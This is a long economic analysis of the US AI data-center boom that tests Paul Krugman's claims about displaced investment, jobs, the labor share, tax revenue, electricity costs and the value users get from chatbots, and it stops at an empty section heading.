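Krugman and Furman appear to disagree about whether foreign capital is helping to fund the AI boom. The more money comes from abroad, the less the boom has to take from other American investment. Krugman writes that the inflow of the 1990s "isn’t happening this time" and that there is no sign of it in the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. Furman writes that much of the AI investment "has come from abroad".

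Krugman and Furman are describing the same figures. According to Furman, imports for the AI buildout have surged, but the rest of the trade deficit has shrunk, so the overall trade balance is about where it was. A country's trade deficit roughly matches the net capital it receives from abroad, so Krugman is right that the total inflow hasn't risen. Furman is also right that the machines come from other countries.

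Whether foreigners have financed the boom depends on what would have happened to the rest of the trade deficit without it. Tariffs may have been reducing other imports anyway. If so, the total deficit and the inflow of foreign capital would both have fallen without AI, and the boom has kept that capital coming. In Furman's simulation, too, extra equipment imports bring extra foreign financing unless other trade changes to offset them. If instead the boom itself shrank the rest of the deficit, for instance because higher interest rates left Americans with less to spend on imported goods, foreigners have supplied little extra capital and Krugman's account is closer to the truth.

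### The estimate of ten million jobs

Displacement benefits the country if a data center is worth more to it than the warehouse it replaced. Krugman gives two reasons for doubting that investors are choosing well. The tax code favors data centers, especially since Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill changed it, so taxpayers are in effect paying part of the cost. Private companies also make expensive mistakes, and he cites the $80 billion Meta spent on its virtual world, the "metaverse". Neither point shows that AI is such a mistake, but the tax advantage could attract too much investment even if the technology turns out very well.

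Five days later he made a different argument, about workers. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, compares the number of jobs that the same money supports in a data center and elsewhere:

1. A 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8 billion and needs between 50 and 150 workers once it is running, or about 100.
2. The average American worker has about $700,000 of fixed assets to work with.
3. Dividing $8 billion by $700,000 gives more than 10,000 jobs, so a dollar in a data center supports about one percent as many jobs as a dollar elsewhere.
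4. Companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers through 2032, and Krugman assumes that this comes at the expense of other investment. The same capital would have employed roughly ten million more workers elsewhere.

Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million, so his total is on the cautious side of his own method.

Krugman expects employers to need fewer workers for each dollar of capital, which would push down wages and weaken workers' bargaining power until they found jobs on worse terms. He is not predicting ten million unemployed. He traces the idea to the economist David Ricardo, who concluded two centuries ago that machinery could harm workers.

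The effect on wages would be much smaller than the number of jobs suggests. The United States has about 160 million jobs. If it lost the capital that ten million workers use and shared out the rest, each worker would have about 6 percent less to work with. In a standard textbook model, wages fall by about a third of a percent for every percent of capital lost per worker, so they would be about 2 percent lower than otherwise. That is a real loss, but a modest rise in productivity from AI could offset some of it.

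The estimate also uses average fixed assets per worker, but Krugman needs the figure for the investment that AI actually displaces. In the national accounts, total fixed assets include houses and public roads along with machines and offices. Housing seems to be among the investments AI is most likely to have displaced, and a house employs almost nobody once it is built. An unbuilt house is a loss for the family who wanted it, but it eliminates far fewer permanent jobs than the average suggests. But a restaurant or repair shop needs much less than $700,000 per worker, so if higher interest rates stop people from opening small businesses, each dollar of displaced investment eliminates more jobs than Krugman assumes.

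Krugman also fails to account for depreciation over the eight years of spending. Computers make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data center campus, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that AI hardware has a short economic life. If companies spend $10.3 trillion evenly over the eight years and the computers lose their value over five, the data centers and their contents would be worth only about $5 trillion at the end of 2032, roughly half of Krugman's $10 trillion.

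This matters less than it seems, because the jobs at stake depend on how long the displaced assets would have lasted. If the money had gone into apartment blocks and factories, most of them would still have been in use in 2032, long after companies had thrown away the first chips. If other capital wears out at 5 percent a year, about four-fifths of it would have survived, and the 14 million figure would fall to roughly 12 million. The chips' short life even adds to the problem in later years, because companies have to keep finding money to replace them.

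These estimates depend most on the assumption that every dollar spent on data centers displaces a dollar of other investment. Companies were building data centers long before ChatGPT, so some of the $10 trillion would have been spent anyway, and Furman counts only about half of current spending as above the earlier trend. His figures also allow a rough estimate of the displacement. Other private investment has fallen by 0.7 percent of GDP, and the buildout now takes about 2.5 percent. Even if AI caused the whole fall, it has displaced other investment equal to a little over a quarter of what companies spend on it. The ten million would then be about three million, and the cut in wages would be closer to half a percent. Both would be smaller still if tariffs and fading subsidies caused part of the fall, but larger if other investment would have grown without the boom.

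In June Krugman was skeptical that AI would do much harm to labor, though he accepted that it favors owners of capital over workers. He says he changed his mind because the scale of data center spending and the tiny number of data center jobs had become clearer, and because he now interprets the data differently. The spending and job figures are solid. But they imply a drop in labor demand equivalent to millions of jobs only if AI spending displaces other investment almost dollar for dollar, and so far it seems to have displaced much less.

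## Who gains and who pays

The biggest gains from AI so far have gone to shareholders, and the rich own most shares. But "of, by and for oligarchs" is too narrow, because tens of millions of Americans hold shares in AI companies through their retirement accounts, and the boom has brought several states a lot of tax revenue. Workers' share of national income is at a record low, though most of the fall came before AI. How much data centers burden nearby communities depends heavily on tax breaks, electricity rules and permits, which governments can change.

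### From fewer jobs to more oligarchy

Krugman's October 18 column builds on his argument that data centers displace investment that would have employed more people. He expects this displacement to speed up the decline in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. He says that for 25 years the economy has increasingly rewarded wealth over work.

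Krugman rejects what he calls the crude Marxist view that workers and capitalists are two uniform classes. If every household owned the same amount of capital, a lower labor share would mostly change the form of people's income, from wages to dividends. But a small group of people owns so much capital that the shift makes them even richer, and Krugman thinks they use the money to dominate politics.

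A rough calculation shows how much ownership matters. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* puts one percentage point of national income at about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker. In a November speech about AI and inequality, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited figures showing that the richest 1 percent of households hold about a third of wealth and the bottom half hold 2 percent, according to 方 (2026), *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. If $300 billion moved from wages to owners in proportion to wealth, each household in the top 1 percent would receive about $75,000 a year, and each household in the bottom half about $90.

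But a lower labor share doesn't always mean lower wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 55. If data centers add 3 to output and employ nobody, workers still get 55, which is now 53.4 percent of the total. If data centers instead displace 3 of other output, the total stays at 100 and workers get 55 percent of the remaining 97, or about 53.4. The labor share falls by about the same amount in both cases, but workers lose money only in the second. So far AI seems to have displaced much less investment than companies have spent on it, so the first case fits better.

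Krugman's point about oligarchy holds in both cases because the owners' share rises. But the increase may overstate how much richer they get, because the official statistics include in their share the money companies have to spend on replacing AI chips every few years.

Krugman has less evidence that wealth leads to political power. In a primer published by the Stone Center (2025), a research center on inequality, he pointed to Elon Musk's influence over the government and to Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, which he said billionaires loved and the public disliked. Those examples are real, but several states have cut data center tax breaks in 2026, against the interests of some of the world's richest companies.

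### The labor share before and after ChatGPT

The labor share for American businesses outside farming was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that it peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has usually been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

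If the share was in that range when ChatGPT came out, it has since fallen by 1 to 4 points, out of a total decline of more than 13 points since 1960. Roughly 70 to 90 percent of the decline therefore happened before the AI boom. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that in 2022 the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression (abstract quoted in Jayakumar 2026).

Another official measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is even lower, partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this share is on track to be below half this year, which would be the only time since 1929.

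Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks AI had little to do with the decline. He attributes it largely to productivity gains that predate AI and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). In the second quarter, output rose 1.7 percent while hours worked rose 0.3 percent. Pay rose 2.6 percent but was flat or slightly down after inflation, while corporate profit margins reached a record.

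Krugman acknowledges that the labor share was falling before AI, so this history doesn't refute him, but it does mean that today's record low isn't evidence that AI reduced it. Brent Neiman, an economist at the University of Chicago, offers some support for Krugman's forecast. He argues that new technology, with AI as the latest example, probably explains the long decline better than the growing market power of large firms. But his explanation doesn't depend on AI displacing other investment, so Krugman could be right about the labor share even if he is wrong about that displacement.

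Barr said the outcome depends on competition. AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared", or a few companies and their investors might keep most of the gains. Daco sees a precedent for the first outcome in the 1990s. A handful of companies made the early profits then, but cheaper software later raised productivity, and then wages, across the economy. He doesn't assume that AI will follow the same course.

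*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four possibilities for the next 30 years without saying how likely each one is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
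| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| Some jobs disappear | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

Krugman's view of who will gain is closest to the last row, but that row also includes very fast growth and large permanent job losses, neither of which he predicts. The economists also leave out a more hopeful possibility, that AI raises the productivity of less skilled workers most, though they mention research suggesting that it could.

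### Who owns the shares

Investors have made large gains in the stock market during the AI boom. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

Many people own a little stock. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58 percent of families owned shares, counting those in retirement accounts, though only 21 percent held any directly. Furman's figures imply that the whole market has risen by about 70 percent. Someone who had $50,000 in a broad index fund in late 2022 would therefore have gained about $35,000, including roughly $14,000 from the seven companies, which is much more than "hardly any" benefit.

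But a family with $5 million in the same fund gained $3.5 million, and two in five families had no shares. The Fed's separate data on household wealth show that the richest tenth own close to 90 percent of the shares and mutual funds held outside workplace retirement plans, while the bottom half own about 1 percent. Workplace plans spread ownership more widely, but people who earned enough to save still benefit most from them.

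According to an April essay quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), probably no more than 3 percent of households own a stake in the AI companies or in the mostly private firms that finance them. That figure may be right for private companies, but it is far too low if it includes companies such as Microsoft, which almost every index fund owns.

The phrase "for oligarchs" describes where most of the money goes, but it leaves out the other people who gain. Much of the middle class gains enough to matter for retirement, while the poorer half of the country gains very little. These gains can also disappear before people sell their shares, which is a bigger danger for someone about to retire than for a billionaire.

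### What governments collect and what they give up

Recent figures support Smith on the benefits to public finances. Marsden (2026) reports in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* that a September analysis put California's expected tax revenue over three years $53 billion above earlier assumptions, largely because of AI-driven capital gains. That is about $450 per resident a year. California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, so the state gets a good share when technology investors and employees sell their stock.

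Other states' gains are harder to attribute to AI. New York raised its revenue forecast for the year by $8.1 billion, but Wall Street's profits came partly from mergers and busy trading as well as AI. Minnesota expects a $5.7 billion balance and credits AI investment for the better outlook, though $5 billion of that carries over from the current budget. California still expects deficits, and a fall in technology shares would make them worse.

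The federal government can't count on a similar gain in tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues estimate that in their first scenario, federal debt would be lower by 39 percent of GDP after 30 years. Only 2 of those percentage points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while about 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security payments to people already retired rise with prices and not with wages. Unless Congress changed the rules, much of the fiscal benefit would come from retirees and people on benefits falling behind everyone else. According to the essay on New Savanna, a shift in income from workers to owners would also reduce federal revenue, because investment income is often taxed less than wages.

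Local governments can collect a lot of tax revenue from data centers. The usual example is Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, which has the world's highest concentration of them. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reports that the county expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year. That is almost 40 percent of its total, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), and the county has cut property taxes by about 30 percent over ten years. The libertarian Cato Institute cites an estimate by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that a typical homeowner there would pay about $5,800 more a year without data centers. The estimate assumes that the county would still have spent just as much.

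Loudoun's success is hard to copy. The county has been adding data centers for nearly 30 years, and it has had to keep approving new ones because their equipment brings in less tax as it ages. It is now putting some of the tax revenue into a reserve fund. One retired resident told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more in property tax to stop the building. The estimated saving is much larger than that, but her surroundings would also be noisier if the building continued.

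Tax exemptions offset part of these gains. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* reports that 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state over $700 million in 2024, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. Cato put the 2024 cost at more than $1 billion and expected nearly twice as much in 2025. So Loudoun's homeowners get lower property taxes, while Virginians in areas without data centers help make up the state's lost revenue.

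Sowers also reports opponents' argument that Virginia's exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in, but the 2024 figures don't support it, since Cato puts the extra local revenue in Northern Virginia at more than $2 billion. By 2025 the exemptions may have cost about as much as the taxes brought in.

The comparison depends on whether companies would have built in the state without the exemption. Cato believes they would have, in which case the state gave up the money for nothing. If they would have gone elsewhere, the state got some revenue in return. AI Now says that the few states that have calculated the return lose between 52 and 70 cents for every dollar of sales tax they waive. Cato and AI Now largely agree on subsidies, although Cato opposes most regulation of data centers and AI Now is one of the industry's sharpest critics.

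Some states have begun to tax data centers more. Since July, Virginia has charged them 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, Marsden reports. A 200-megawatt campus running at full power would pay about $19 million a year. The state can keep up to $600 million a year from the tax, roughly a third of what Cato expected the exemption to cost in 2025. Maine and Nebraska have repealed their incentives, and North Carolina now taxes data centers' electricity. But Wisconsin could forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028.

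Smith is therefore right that the boom brings in public money, but the amount depends on where people live and what their governments gave away to get it.

### Electricity, water and air

Data centers can raise or lower other people's electricity prices. Suppose a utility spends $60 million a year on power plants and lines and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so those costs add 6 cents to the price of each. If the utility has capacity to spare, a data center that uses another 200 million kilowatt-hours lowers this to 5 cents. If the utility has to spend another $30 million a year to serve the data center, the cost rises to 7.5 cents for everyone, unless the data center pays for the extra capacity itself.

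Cato cites a peer-reviewed study which found that data centers made average US retail electricity rates "fall modestly" between 2015 and 2024. By that estimate, data centers caused none of the rise in the national average over those years. But Alvarez and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026), found that electricity prices rose in places where data centers grew. House prices also rose there, which helps owners and hurts renters.

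A national average can fall while prices rise near data centers, so both studies may be right. The national study also ends before much of the AI buildout. According to *Who Pays for the AI Revolution*, an opinion column in Splice Today, wholesale power costs in PJM, the country's largest electricity market, rose about 75 percent in a year, largely because of data centers. Household bills rise less because they also cover local wires and because utilities buy much of their power in advance. Those figures don't show how much data centers contributed to the recent rise in household bills, but the national study is a poor basis for assuming they contributed nothing.

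Better rules could spare households the costs. An executive at the Indiana utility NIPSCO writes in Fortune (2026) that Amazon and Alphabet will pay for their own electric service and return an expected $1.4 billion to existing customers, though this is the company's account of its own deal. In June, federal regulators told all six regional grid operators under their authority to revise or justify their rules on who pays for such upgrades.

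Data centers' water use is a smaller national problem than people think. Cato quotes an estimate that they directly consumed 17.5 billion gallons in 2023, about 0.3 percent of the public supply. That figure excludes the water power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity. A large campus can also strain the supply in a dry county where it draws on the same wells as everyone else.

Air pollution is stronger evidence for the complaint about oligarchs. Musk's company xAI ran its Memphis data centers on dozens of gas turbines, most of them without air-quality permits for about a year, according to *Who Pays for AI’s Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026). The company called the turbines temporary and put them on wheels. Shareholders benefited from the quick construction, while the exhaust went into a majority-Black neighborhood that already had the most emergency room visits for asthma in Tennessee.

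### Whether better terms would be enough

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, has argued for a pause in data center building. Krugman recommends Bernstein's ideas for making the construction jobs good ones, and Smith likes some but not all of his proposals for spreading the benefits more broadly. A pause would give governments time to set conditions on wages, electricity costs or taxes before companies commit to a site, but it would also delay the construction jobs.

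Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, argues in *Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers* (2026) that officials should be cautious about rejecting a data center proposal immediately, and should negotiate terms that protect residents and bring them benefits. The Center on Rural Innovation likewise says in *Rural Communities Shouldn’t Just Host the AI Economy* that small towns have more leverage than they think, because technology companies need their land, power and political support.

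But towns often bargain from a weak position. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes a secretive process that sets places against each other and rushes officials into complicated deals. Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order* reports that 25 of 31 Virginia communities with data centers had signed nondisclosure agreements. It proposes banning these agreements and giving residents 90 days' notice, the name of the company that will use the building and at least three public hearings. State law can also limit what towns can demand. According to the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*, Texas stops local governments from requiring community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises things such as local hiring.

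A town that demands more may also lose the project to a neighbor that demands less. States that drop their exemptions face the same problem, so common rules would probably achieve more than tough negotiation in a few places.

Cato concludes that most of the real problems come from policy rather than data centers themselves. That is convincing for subsidies, electricity costs and unpermitted turbines, but it doesn't address objections to who owns the technology. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) argues that the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies is the greater danger, and that opposing data centers should be only a starting point.

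Krugman's complaint is more about inequality than about the technology. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026), he asks readers to imagine AI arriving in the mid-twentieth century, when earnings and wealth in America were much more equal. He thinks today's inequality will make AI more harmful. On that view, the same data centers, with the same few employees, would be less of a problem in a country where more people owned a meaningful share of the profits.

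Local deals can do little to offset a shift of income from workers to owners. If ten counties each collected as much from data centers as Loudoun does, together they would raise $13 billion a year, less than 0.05 percent of national income. If AI shifts several percentage points of national income from workers to owners, as Krugman fears, governments would have to respond mainly by taxing profits and capital gains, or by giving more people a stake in the companies.

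## What people get from using AI

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, mostly for free, and most users would want payment to give them up. So Krugman's title is false if "nothing" includes what people get from using AI. But only a minority of users value it highly, and the typical user would give it up for about $11 a month. There is little sign so far that AI has raised workers' pay.

Smith was right that the September column "basically ignored" the benefits to consumers. He compares AI with the internet and cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. A count of jobs at internet companies would have missed most of those gains. In his 2025 Asia Times essay, Smith says he spent most of his life dreaming of something like modern AI and now "(mostly)" loves it. But most Americans probably get less from AI than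 someone who, like Smith, writes for a living.

### Who uses AI

TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adults in a February Pew survey used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. About a quarter of adults used them daily, and 4 percent used them almost constantly (Pew Research Center, 2026). ChatGPT use differs greatly by age (Pew Research Center, 2026).

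| Share who have used ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| Ages 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Richer and better-educated people use AI more. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 Census Bureau survey that asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the previous two months. The share was 40.2 percent among households with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7 percent among those with $150,000 or more. It was 29.6 percent for people who had not finished high school, 46.1 percent for those with only a high school diploma, and higher for those who had attended college.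 Even so, AI use is spread much more equally than AI profits, since the poorer half of the country owns hardly any stock.

People mostly use AI for ordinary things. In the Census survey, 35.1 percent reported using it to search for information, 22.9 percent to come up with ideas, 20.9 percent for help with work and 11.7 percent for help with school. About 4.5 percent, or 12 million people, had used AI instead of hiring someone. This can save a family a lot of money, but it also means less paid work for others.

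### How economists put a value on it

Gross domestic product counts what people pay for a service, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly. Economists measure the benefit to users by estimating consumer surplus, the most that users would pay minus what they actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot but uses the free version has a surplus of $30 a month.

Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) published the first prominent estimate in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, which put the value of AI tools to American users at $97 billion in 2024. Collis later explained in a presentation that they had multiplied 82.3 million users by an average value of $98 a month for 12 months. He put the companies' US revenue from these tools at about $7 billion, so users received roughly 93 percent of the total gain.

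A newer estimate comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They surveyed AI users in March 2026 and kept 1,908 responses after removing unreliable ones. Their calculation had four steps:

1. They asked each person whether, in return for a payment, they would go without ChatGPT and every similar AI tool for a month. A computer chose the payment at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.
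2. They fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each payment.
3. They took the median from the point where half of users would accept ($11.40) and the mean from the area under the curve up to $500 ($124.50).
4. They multiplied the mean by 12 months and by 115.3 million users, which is 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64.

The result is $124.50 × 12 × 115.3 million, or about $172 billion a year. The curve has this form:

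share who refuse = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)

Here p is the payment offered, m is the median, and b determines how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. Matching both the median and the mean in the paper requires a b of about 0.4, which makes refusals fall very slowly. Roughly 27 percent of users would accept $1, but nearly a quarter would still refuse $200.

The researchers asked users how much money they would accept to give up the tools, because they already had them. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so asking what users would pay would have produced a lower figure.

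Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, up from $116 billion in July 2025 by the same method. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so that increase came from more people using AI. It is too early to say whether the fall means anything, but the tools were improving quickly during those months, so one would have expected users to value them more.

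### What a typical user gets

Users value AI at an average of $124.50 a month, or almost $1,500 a year, but the median is only $11.40 a month, or about $137 a year. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published estimate.

The mean is the right figure for calculating the national total, but Krugman's claim is about regular Americans, so the median is the right figure for judging it. Suppose nine people value AI at $10 each and one values it at $1,000. Multiplying the mean of $109 by ten gives the correct total of $1,090, while multiplying the median of $10 by ten gives only $100. But the typical person in the group gets $10 of value, not $109.

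The median for users also leaves out people who don't use AI, who were 44 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 in the paper's calculation. Together with the users who would give up AI for $1, they make up about 59 percent of that age group. So the median adult under 65 gets less than a dollar a month from using AI directly, even though the average user gets well over $100. Non-users may still benefit when a doctor or a repair shop uses AI well, but this method doesn't count that.

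The $172 billion total can be roughly right while Krugman is nearly right about the median user. That user's valuation is also rising quickly. It was only $3.39 in July 2025 (the paper gives $2.27 elsewhere), so the typical user may get considerably more from AI in a few years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar people, the median valuation was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. It was also $9.10 higher for people who used AI for work and $9.40 higher for men. College education made no statistically significant difference, and income made little. Low-income people who use AI may therefore gain about as much from it as high-income users do, though fewer of them use it.

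### Whether the estimate is too high

In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 argues that the published total is five to ten times too high. He estimates about $25 billion a year, with a plausible range of $5 billion to $60 billion. His main reason is that people ask for more money to give something up than they would pay for it. A 2002 review of many studies comparing the two amounts found that the first was about seven times the second. Dividing $124.50 a month by seven gives about $18 a month, which produces his $25 billion estimate.

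That adjustment is too mechanical. The ratio is an average across very different goods, and payment for a loss is arguably the right measure when people already have the thing. But the adjustment does show how much the total depends on the wording of one hypothetical question. Nobody in the survey had to give up AI, and nobody lost real money by refusing $200. Refusals at that level matter because about half of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500.

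He also objects that people could go back to search engines and Wikipedia. Respondents presumably took that into account, because the question was about losing only AI. He points out that users have an average of 2.6 AI products. That shows that one chatbot can replace another, which would matter if the question had been about losing only ChatGPT.

His objection about work is better. Nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for their jobs, and some of the value they reported may belong to their employers. An economist who counted a saved hour as both the worker's surplus and the company's profit would count it twice.

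Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million consumers in *Competition in Generative AI*. They found that 2.9 percent of US consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000. The four companies kept only 20 to 45 percent of their subscribers for a year, according to Lisa (2026) in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*.

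Users could value AI at $124.50 a month and still not pay $20 for it, because they can use it for free. The blogger's argument that most of them would pay therefore doesn't hold. Someone who gets $100 of value from the free version and $110 from the paid one has no reason to spend $20 on the upgrade. Low spending can even be a sign of high consumer surplus. Egan and colleagues found that customers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as interchangeable. They conclude that competition will probably hold prices down and leave consumers with a large share of the gains, unless one company's models become much better than the others.

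Even so, the card data make the highest valuations hard to believe. If we divide the share of adults who pay for a chatbot by the share who use one, about 6 percent of users pay, yet nearly a quarter supposedly value AI at more than $200 a month. Some of them get a subscription from their employer, but many of the others should be willing to pay $20 for a better version.

The sample may be part of the explanation. A quarter of the people Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had a paid subscription, including those provided by employers, and 56 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. All had signed up to take online surveys. The researchers used outside data to estimate how many Americans use AI, but that doesn't correct the estimate of how much each user values it.

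The estimate could also be too low. The calculation leaves out any value above $500 a month, although 12 percent of respondents rejected the highest offer. Losing AI for a year might also be more than 12 times as bad as losing it for a month, because people can put off some tasks for a few weeks. Still, the sample and the hypothetical question are bigger problems, so $172 billion is more likely too high than too low. Even $25 billion would be hard to reconcile with the claim that AI does nothing for Americans.

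### Whether workers keep the gains

When AI saves an employee an hour, the employee may not be the one who benefits. The employee might go home earlier or do the same job with less stress. But the employer might instead expect more work for the same pay, and if competing firms do the same, customers may eventually get lower prices. In that case, the employee doesn't clearly gain unless the higher output leads to a raise.

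Many workers have no savings from AI to keep yet because they don't use it in their jobs. The Next Web (2026) reports that 21 percent of US workers in Pew's survey used AI at work, up from 16 percent in 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People in many occupations use AI, but within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers do.

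Many AI users say it helps them. In the Census survey, 42 percent of respondents reported a productivity boost. Users surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that AI supported about 20 percent of their work on average, with a median of 10 percent. But a task that AI supports may not take any less time, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The evidence on pay is weaker. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that trials and other studies now cover fields such as customer support, software development and legal analysis. Much of this research measures how fast and how well people work, which matters to employers whether or not pay goes up. Carollo and colleagues found that overall effects on the labor market had been small and somewhat mixed, and that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. With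 so little use, average pay would barely change even if an employer using AI gave generous raises.

Workers are also likely to keep only part of the gain. An employee who is the only one in the office using AI can finish early and tell nobody. Once everyone has the same tool, managers find out how long the work takes and can set higher targets. Self-employed people keep the whole gain until their clients start asking for lower prices.

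People who use AI for work would want an extra $9.10 a month to give it up, which is indirect evidence that they get something from it. If employers took the entire benefit, these workers would have little reason to ask for more. But some may be thinking of how badly they would do without AI while their colleagues still had it. In that case, their answers would reflect a wish to protect their jobs and wouldn't show that AI had made them better off.

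Krugman's claim holds up fairly well on income. Most workers have seen no raise they can attribute to AI, and their employers partly decide how any time it saves them is used.

### Why people dislike tools they use

In *Who's Afraid of AI?*, written for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Dawson (2026) argues that the wide use of AI is evidence that people benefit from it. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value better than their opinions do. It is a good argument against Krugman's claim that AI does nothing for Americans, but it doesn't explain their hostility, because use and dislike have grown together.

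The Annenberg survey found that heavy users think much better of AI than people who never use it. But people who already like a technology are more likely to take it up, so this doesn't show that using AI changes people's minds. Wider use seems to have done little for AI's reputation. The share of adults using chatbots rose by 16 percentage points in two years. Yet in 2024, The Next Web notes, 17 percent of the public told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, and only 16 percent now think it will benefit society. Bad news about AI may have offset some good experiences with it.

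Young adults are the most likely to use ChatGPT but also the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar users, younger people also wanted less money to give it up. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, but men use them more often and women are more skeptical of AI's effect on their lives.

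Some of this use isn't really voluntary. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Sixty percent read them, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026). Many readers surely find them handy, but a person who reads whatever appears at the top of the page hasn't chosen AI the way someone who opens a chatbot has. In the Census survey, only 14 percent of people trusted the information they got from AI.

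Krugman wrote in June that people felt companies were forcing AI on them. The surplus estimates can't capture this because they have no way to record that a product makes someone worse off. A person who would pay to get AI out of their search results can only accept the payment offered to give it up, and so counts as valuing AI at close to zero. The estimates also exclude people who have never used AI, who may be the most annoyed by having to deal with it.

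The benefits may also seem small compared with what people fear losing. The median user gets about $137 of value a year. If a worker who earns $50,000 thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI will cost them six months' pay, their expected loss is $250. On those figures, the worker could reasonably enjoy using a chatbot and still wish that nobody had invented it.

Most users, however, aren't worried about their own jobs. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, only about 20 percent thought that technology of any kind was likely to eliminate their job within five years, and 64 percent thought it unlikely. Many of them must be among the 71 percent of Americans who expect AI to leave fewer jobs overall. They worry about other people, or about their children, and getting help with emails won't relieve that worry.

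People can also approve of their own use of AI but disapprove of the companies behind it. Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew said in a statement quoted by The Next Web that Americans may use AI but are "still highly skeptical of it". One person who stops using a chatbot won't save any jobs or make OpenAI less powerful, and will lose the convenience. Students may use AI because they would fall behind their classmates without it, but might be happier if the whole class had to give it up. This weakens the argument from revealed preference. It also weakens the surplus estimates, because researchers asked people about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. To find out whether Americans think they are better off with AI, researchers would also have to ask how people would feel if everyone lost it at once.

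## What voters and local governments have done

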